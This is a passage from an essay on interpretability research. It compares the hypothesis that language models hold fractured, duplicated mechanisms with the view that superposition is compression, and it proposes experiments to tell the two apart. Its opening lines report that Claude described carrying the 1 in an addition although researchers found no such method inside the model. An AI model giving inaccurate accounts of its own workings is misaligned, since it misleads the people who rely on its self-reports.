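That finding is a reason for caution when judging a model from the outside, including by its explanations of itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but they found no evidence of that method inside the model.

In Kumar and colleagues' first behavioural example, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten, in all three trials. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. GPT-3 may have had separate counters for stationery and animals, or a single counter that sometimes received the wrong numbers. The citation experiment shows how the second could happen. Before Claude's adding features can help, other parts of the model have to detect that the text calls for addition and pick out what to add. If they fail in an unfamiliar context,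 the answer will be wrong even if the model has a single, perfect adder. GPT-4's success is just as ambiguous, since it may have one good counter or several.

Kumar and colleagues' later examples have similar problems. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but not the corresponding words in a sentence. But replacing words is harder, because if "I" becomes "you", the next word, "am", is no longer grammatical, and the model has to leave it uncorrected. Kumar and colleagues see the failure as a hint that grammar and following instructions are entangled, which is a reasonable guess. The failure doesn't show that the model has two procedures for replacing items in a list.

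Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, in which some language models did worse on a popular set of school mathematics problems when only the numbers changed. This may be because the models had memorised the original problems, rather than because they have two ways of calculating.

A model can give inconsistent answers without treating versions of a question differently. If it has a 97 per cent chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it will get all five versions of a question right only 86 per cent of the time. Fracture would instead make a model fail nearly always on one version and succeed nearly always on another.

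Failures to recall facts come closer to that pattern. Howe and Wingate cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, in which leading models could complete a fact in a Wikipedia-like passage but not give it when asked a question. Goldman and colleagues (2025) found that models answering without extended reasoning often couldn't recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia recorded it only in another. These models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it in every context. This could be because they store facts separately for each context, or because they store each fact once but lack some of the ways to retrieve it.

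A stronger test would be to retrain a model to use a new method in one context and measure how much it improves in others. Kumar and colleagues argue that if a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in calculus won't help it in physics. Good transfer would be hard to explain without a shared mechanism, though poor transfer wouldn't prove that the model had two.

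### A prediction about the frontier of knowledge

If Kumar and colleagues are right to worry about the edge of human knowledge, fractured models should handle new material poorly where data is scarce, which is where people most want help from AI.

Research mathematics is a hard test for this prediction. A model can't retrieve a construction that no text contains. To prove an open conjecture with such a construction, the model has to combine ideas across a long argument in which every step must be correct.

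On the simplest reading, such a proof weakens the hypothesis, because a model whose concepts failed outside familiar contexts should find that kind of work especially difficult. If the model is fractured anyway, the fracture hasn't prevented it from doing original work.

A defender can reply that ample data and computation compensate for the fault. A new theorem isn't necessarily in a sparse area, because its proof may combine techniques that appear in thousands of papers. Models can also practise on mathematical problems whose answers software can check, which adds data where people have written little. A checker also allows an unreliable model to succeed through repeated attempts. If each attempt at a step has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 99 per cent of the time, and the checker will find it, though the finished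 proof won't show how many attempts failed.

This reply is plausible, but if every success at the frontier is taken to show that coverage was good after all, the prediction no longer rules anything out. Without this reply, the prediction is that models will be clumsy with new ideas, and every original proof by a model counts against it. Such proofs are weaker evidence against the claim about the insides of models, because a proof is only an output, and the skull network showed that a patchwork can produce a perfect output. To defend the prediction, its supporters would have to say in advance which subjects are sparsely covered, and then show that models need far more attempts in those subjects, or fail in subjects where their work can't be checked automatically.

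### Whether coverage decides

The defender's reply assumes that a model unifies what it learns about topics it has seen often and leaves what it learns about other topics fragmented. This is plausible because storing a separate answer for every case uses capacity, so a general rule saves more capacity as the number of cases grows. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a consistent result by Morris and colleagues (2026), who found that a model memorises until it reaches its capacity and only then begins to learn relations among the examples and generalise. For example, a model that can store a thousand separate sums could fit its training data without a general rule until that data contained more than a thousand sums.

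However, Morris and colleagues' result concerns the capacity of a whole model, which all topics share, so it doesn't by itself predict that a model will unify arithmetic but not some rare subject. The order of events is also disputed. The paper that describes their result reports a smooth transition in the opposite direction, from generalisation-based representations to memorisation-based ones.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, provide better evidence that coverage matters locally. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how far a single training example dominated each generated sample. Within the same model, one example usually dominated where training examples were sparse, and the model blended several where they were dense. Adding training data weakened this contrast. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories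 Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) found that text diffusion models change sharply as the dataset grows. With little data, a model restored damaged training sentences perfectly but failed on new ones. With enough data, it restored both equally well.

These studies measure whether a model generalises, not how many mechanisms it uses. When Llama does arithmetic, for example, its neurons apply to whole families of problems, so it isn't simply recalling stored answers, but it still relies on thousands of narrow rules. Addition must also be among the best-covered topics in any collection of text, so coverage alone is probably not enough to produce a single algorithm.

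Howe and Wingate's results suggest the same thing. Their smallest models trained on thousands of times more text than is usual for their size and still kept separate copies. Translation pairs and the extra objective helped only when there were many vocabularies, so the number of different contexts that must share a model's capacity may matter more than the amount of data. That would fit Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that a network might discover symmetry if it had to draw enough different skulls.

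Researchers could test the coverage proposal inside a model by comparing ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 6 + 7 is written 14. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which language models did worse in base 9 than in base 10. An experimenter could find the features that add 6 and 7 in ordinary sums, swap them for those that add 6 and 8, and see whether the base 9 answer changes from 14 to 15. If it does, the model is reusing its ordinary adder and converting the result. If it doesn't, and other features produce the answer, the model has learned a separate mechanism for adding in base 9.

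## Whether superposition is a sign of a poor representation

A language model can have neurons that are hard to interpret, and it can also keep several copies of one mechanism. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these problems are connected. They briefly suggest that fracture and entanglement may partly explain why large models are so hard to interpret, and they call superposition and polysemanticity "likely consequences" of fractured, entangled circuitry. If they are right, hard-to-interpret neurons are a symptom of bad organisation, and a better-organised network should have fewer of them.

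The more common view is that superposition is a form of compression. Elhage and colleagues showed that a network with more sparse features than neurons can do better by storing them in overlapping directions than by dropping most of them. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result as a spectrum, in which the most common and important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share neurons. On this view, a polysemantic neuron is not a fault, because the features that share it are rarely active at the same time. Shi and colleagues define a measure of the gain from superposition, the "superposition benefit", which compares how well a layer's features can be recovered with the best recovery possible if all the stored features were at right angles in a layer of the same width.

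Sheppard and colleagues share the worry about fracture but don't extend it to superposition. They say that hard-to-interpret representations aren't necessarily bad, and that they are not claiming polysemanticity accompanies fracture. A network may have learned something alien but good, and they think nobody yet understands good representation well enough to tell that from a jumble of heuristics.

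Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "entangled" in two senses. Kumar and colleagues define entanglement as influence between behaviours that should be independent, for example when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a generated picture also change the leaves in the background. But they also describe superposition as "entangling" several features within single neurons. Two features can share a neuron and still have independent effects on the output, so features that share neurons aren't always entangled in the first sense.

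### Counting pencils and animals

A hypothetical network receives a list of pencils, animals or both and outputs the number of things on the list. One of its layers has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and later layers use these two activations to compute the answer. The layer may be clean or superposed, and the network may have one counter or two, which gives four combinations.

In a clean and unified network, the first neuron's activation is the number of things on the list, whatever they are, and the second neuron responds to French text. A list of four pencils and a list of four geese both give the activations (4, 0).

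In a clean but fractured network, the first neuron counts pencils and the second counts animals, and each has its own adding mechanism in the earlier layers. Four pencils give (4, 0), four geese give (0, 4), and later layers add the two activations. Both neurons are monosemantic, and the answers are correct. But if further training improved how the network adds pencils, the network would still add animals the old way.

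A superposed but unified network has one counter, but its two neurons have to represent three features: the count, French and computer code. Suppose the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, with the count along (−0.5, 0.866). Four pencils give (−2, 3.46), and so do four geese. Neither neuron looks like a counter, because each also responds to at least one other feature. Yet the network does all its adding in one place, and later layers can read the total along one direction.

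In a superposed and fractured network, the three features are the pencil count, the animal count and French, and each count has its own adding mechanism. The network gives the right answer for four pencils alone or four geese alone, because ReLU removes the negative interference. With four of each, interference from the other count reduces each readout to 4 − 2 = 2, so the network outputs 4, while the clean but fractured network correctly outputs 8.

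The table shows what a researcher would find in each case.

| Network | Neurons examined one at a time | Sparse autoencoder | Effect on animal counts of changing how the network adds pencils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unified | One clean counter | One counter, or one for each kind of thing | Animal counts change too |
| Clean, fractured | Two clean counters | Two counters | None |
| Superposed, unified | Muddled neurons | One counter, or one for each kind of thing | Animal counts change too |
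| Superposed, fractured | Muddled neurons | Two counters | Perhaps a slight disturbance, if the mechanisms share neurons |

Examining neurons one at a time can show that each responds to a mixture of things, but not how many counters the network has. A sparse autoencoder handles such neurons better, but it can make one counter look like several. In a real model, the activations would encode what is on the list as well as how many items there are. If the directions for "animals" and for the count are at right angles and each has strength 1, two separate dictionary entries give an L1 penalty of 2, while a single entry for "counted animals" gives only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate counter for each kind of thing, even if the model uses one counter for everything.

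Of these methods, only changing a mechanism in one context and testing it in another directly tests for fracture, and this test works only if the researcher changes the right part. Two clean neurons might sort the results of one shared adder. Changing the pencil neuron would then leave sums about animals unaffected, even though the network adds in only one place. The researcher has to change the adding step itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they altered Claude's last-digit feature in a citation.

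The weight sweeps that Kumar and colleagues used have the opposite weakness. In the superposed but unified network, changing one weight on a shared neuron can alter both the count and the handling of code, which looks like entanglement. Sweeping in random directions wouldn't solve this, because no rotation can give three features separate axes in a two-neuron layer.

### When interference becomes entanglement

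Interference is an error in reading features, whereas entanglement is a fault in what the network does and can occur even when the features' directions don't overlap. For example, the directions for "animals" and the count could be at right angles, but a stray connection from "animals" to the adding mechanism could still raise every animal count by one.

Conversely, interference can be harmless. It affects behaviour only if the overlapping features are active together, the readout doesn't remove the error and a later layer uses the result. Suppose the "animals" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with the count feature, and later layers round the count to the nearest whole number. If "animals" is active at strength 3, it adds 0.3 to the count, so nine geese give 9.3 and the answer is still 9. At strength 6, they give 9.6 and the answer becomes 10. The kind of object now affects the count, as it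 did in GPT-3, even though the network has only one counter.

Training tends to remove such errors from combinations of features that appear often in the data, and where there was room, the toy networks kept features that occurred together at right angles to each other. Interference is therefore likely to be worst on new combinations. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to handle new material poorly too, so poor performance on new material isn't enough to tell whether the cause is interference or fracture.

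In one of their examples, the image generator in GPT-4o could, in March 2025, draw a man with an extra thumb but failed every time with an ape. They take this as a hint that the model has two separate procedures for arranging fingers. But this failure is hard to interpret, because it could also occur if the model had a single procedure and the features for "ape" interfered with it.

Superposition can also cause trouble when someone retrains a network. Changing a weight on a shared neuron affects every feature that uses the neuron, so training a network to count better could make it worse at French. Shi and colleagues also list adversarial vulnerability, a network's tendency to make mistakes when its input is slightly altered, among the phenomena that researchers have tried to explain by superposition. Compression may still be worthwhile, but its defenders can't assume that it has no drawbacks.

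### Whether fracture causes superposition

The counting network shows one way that Kumar and colleagues could be right. Two neurons can represent one count and "French" at right angles. If the network splits the count into two redundant copies and still has to represent "French", it has three features in two dimensions, so some of them have to overlap.

Fracture alone isn't enough to produce superposition, though, since the clean but fractured network has two counters and no superposition. It isn't necessary either, since the toy networks developed superposition even though their features couldn't be split. So fracture can at most add to superposition that would often exist without it.

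The addition may be small. Suppose a layer of 4,000 neurons encodes a million features and nine in ten of them are redundant copies. Merging the copies would still leave 100,000 features, or 25 per neuron. Copies are also cheaper to store than their number suggests, because a network that uses each copy in a different context has no more features active at once. If the dimensions needed are proportional to $k\log n$, as in several of the capacity results, going from 100,000 features to a million raises the requirement by only 20 per cent. (Computing the copies may take many more neurons than storing them.)

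If a layer can store copies this easily, that could also help keep them separate, because training would put little pressure on the layer to merge them. That would fit Howe and Wingate's finding that two vocabularies are harder to merge than eight.

In Kumar and colleagues' account, fracture can begin when a language model meets arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus problems require arithmetic before the model has learned to do it well, so training encourages the model to develop makeshift arithmetic just for calculus. This explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of neurons. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that training a network only to reduce its prediction error systematically produces fractured, entangled representations, but leaves experiments to later work. Neither argument shows that fracture leads to superposition.

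The skull networks also suggest that fracture doesn't require a shortage of neurons, since the tidy solution would have fitted into the trained copy.

### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

Both Kumar and colleagues and the defenders of compression assume that superposition is common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the AI company Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for it. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

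Some of that evidence came from Cammarata and Chris Olah, who in 2019 found the Inception v1 circuit that spreads a car signal over dog neurons and interpreted it as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car signal, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to the news site Newsroom America (2026), the essay attributes this response to a V shape that cats and cars share.

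Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the improved version's were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The small ones represented coarser concepts. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

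This result counts against the view that a shortage of neurons made the original network muddled, because the improved network had no more room than the original. A defender of compression can reply that Cammarata says design faults made the late layers "overflow", which sounds like a shortage of usable room.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90 per cent of these units have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audits include and on what counts as one thing.

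Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that its triggers were unrelated.

Later studies support parts of this picture. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. They found that most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated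 it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

That last figure may not be typical. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, where every token goes through each entire MLP block, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so a complete explanation of one prediction would involve more parts.

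Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret neurons, but superposition would produce much the same result, because the compression account depends on features that share a neuron rarely being active together. If two such features are independent and each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, both will be active in only about one in 200 of the cases where either is.

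Critics of Cammarata's essay thought it claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University described it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

### Clean neurons and good organisation

Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, a clean network can still be fractured. Sheppard and colleagues make a similar point in their response to the essay. They argue that representations may be easier to understand than researchers thought, but that interpretability research still mostly describes them without judging how good they are.

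A neuron's triggers can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its triggers, which have nothing else in common, but its output looks like unified design because the model uses one part to produce "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. These neurons are readable, but they could be redundant copies or could each contribute a different clue.

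The "do it yourself" neuron is harder to classify. Cammarata sees a neuron that has reasonably expanded to cover a related concept. Kumar and colleagues might see entanglement, since the letters "iy" and the idea of home repair should be independent. To decide between these views, a researcher would have to find out whether later layers can treat the letters and the idea differently. It is similarly unclear whether the car neurons are fractured. Separate neurons for particular cars are useful if they capture differences between the cars, but if each also has its own way of finding wheels, the larger network has duplicated a mechanism that the smaller one shared.

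### How to test the causal claim

To test whether fracture causes superposition, researchers would have to vary how fractured a network is while keeping the data, the number of neurons and the frequency of each concept the same. They would then measure how much the features overlap, preferably in networks with equal prediction error, since a network that has learned less may store fewer features.

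Kumar and colleagues' idea about arithmetic and calculus suggests one way to do this. Researchers could train two networks on the same texts, one with arithmetic first and the other with the subjects mixed. They would first have to check that the order changed the number of mechanisms for addition.

Howe and Wingate's vocabulary experiment may be even more suitable, because giving matching tokens the same starting vectors removed the penalty for having several vocabularies. Researchers could next compare how much features overlap in those networks and in the ones that started with unrelated vectors. If fracture causes superposition, the networks with separate copies should have more overlap, and the difference should grow with the number of vocabularies. To test whether superposition causes fracture, researchers could vary the number of neurons and count the copies.

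The organiser networks that Sheppard and colleagues use to encourage regular patterns would be a poor tool for this test. Some versions push a whole layer's activity towards a form that two or four numbers can describe, which could directly change how much features overlap, regardless of any change in the number of mechanisms. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a related warning that most methods for disentangling representations assume the data has only a few underlying factors, so they may fix polysemantic neurons only where there was no superposition.

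The researchers would also need data whose features they know in advance, so they don't have to rely on a sparse autoencoder to find them.

Kumar and colleagues report no test of this kind, and no published experiment seems to vary fracture and measure superposition. The two versions of Inception v1 would allow a quicker check, because they have the same size and training data but very different neurons. Researchers could change a mechanism such as wheel detection for one kind of car and see whether the change affects other kinds. If muddled neurons result from fracture, the original network should have more duplicated mechanisms than the improved one.
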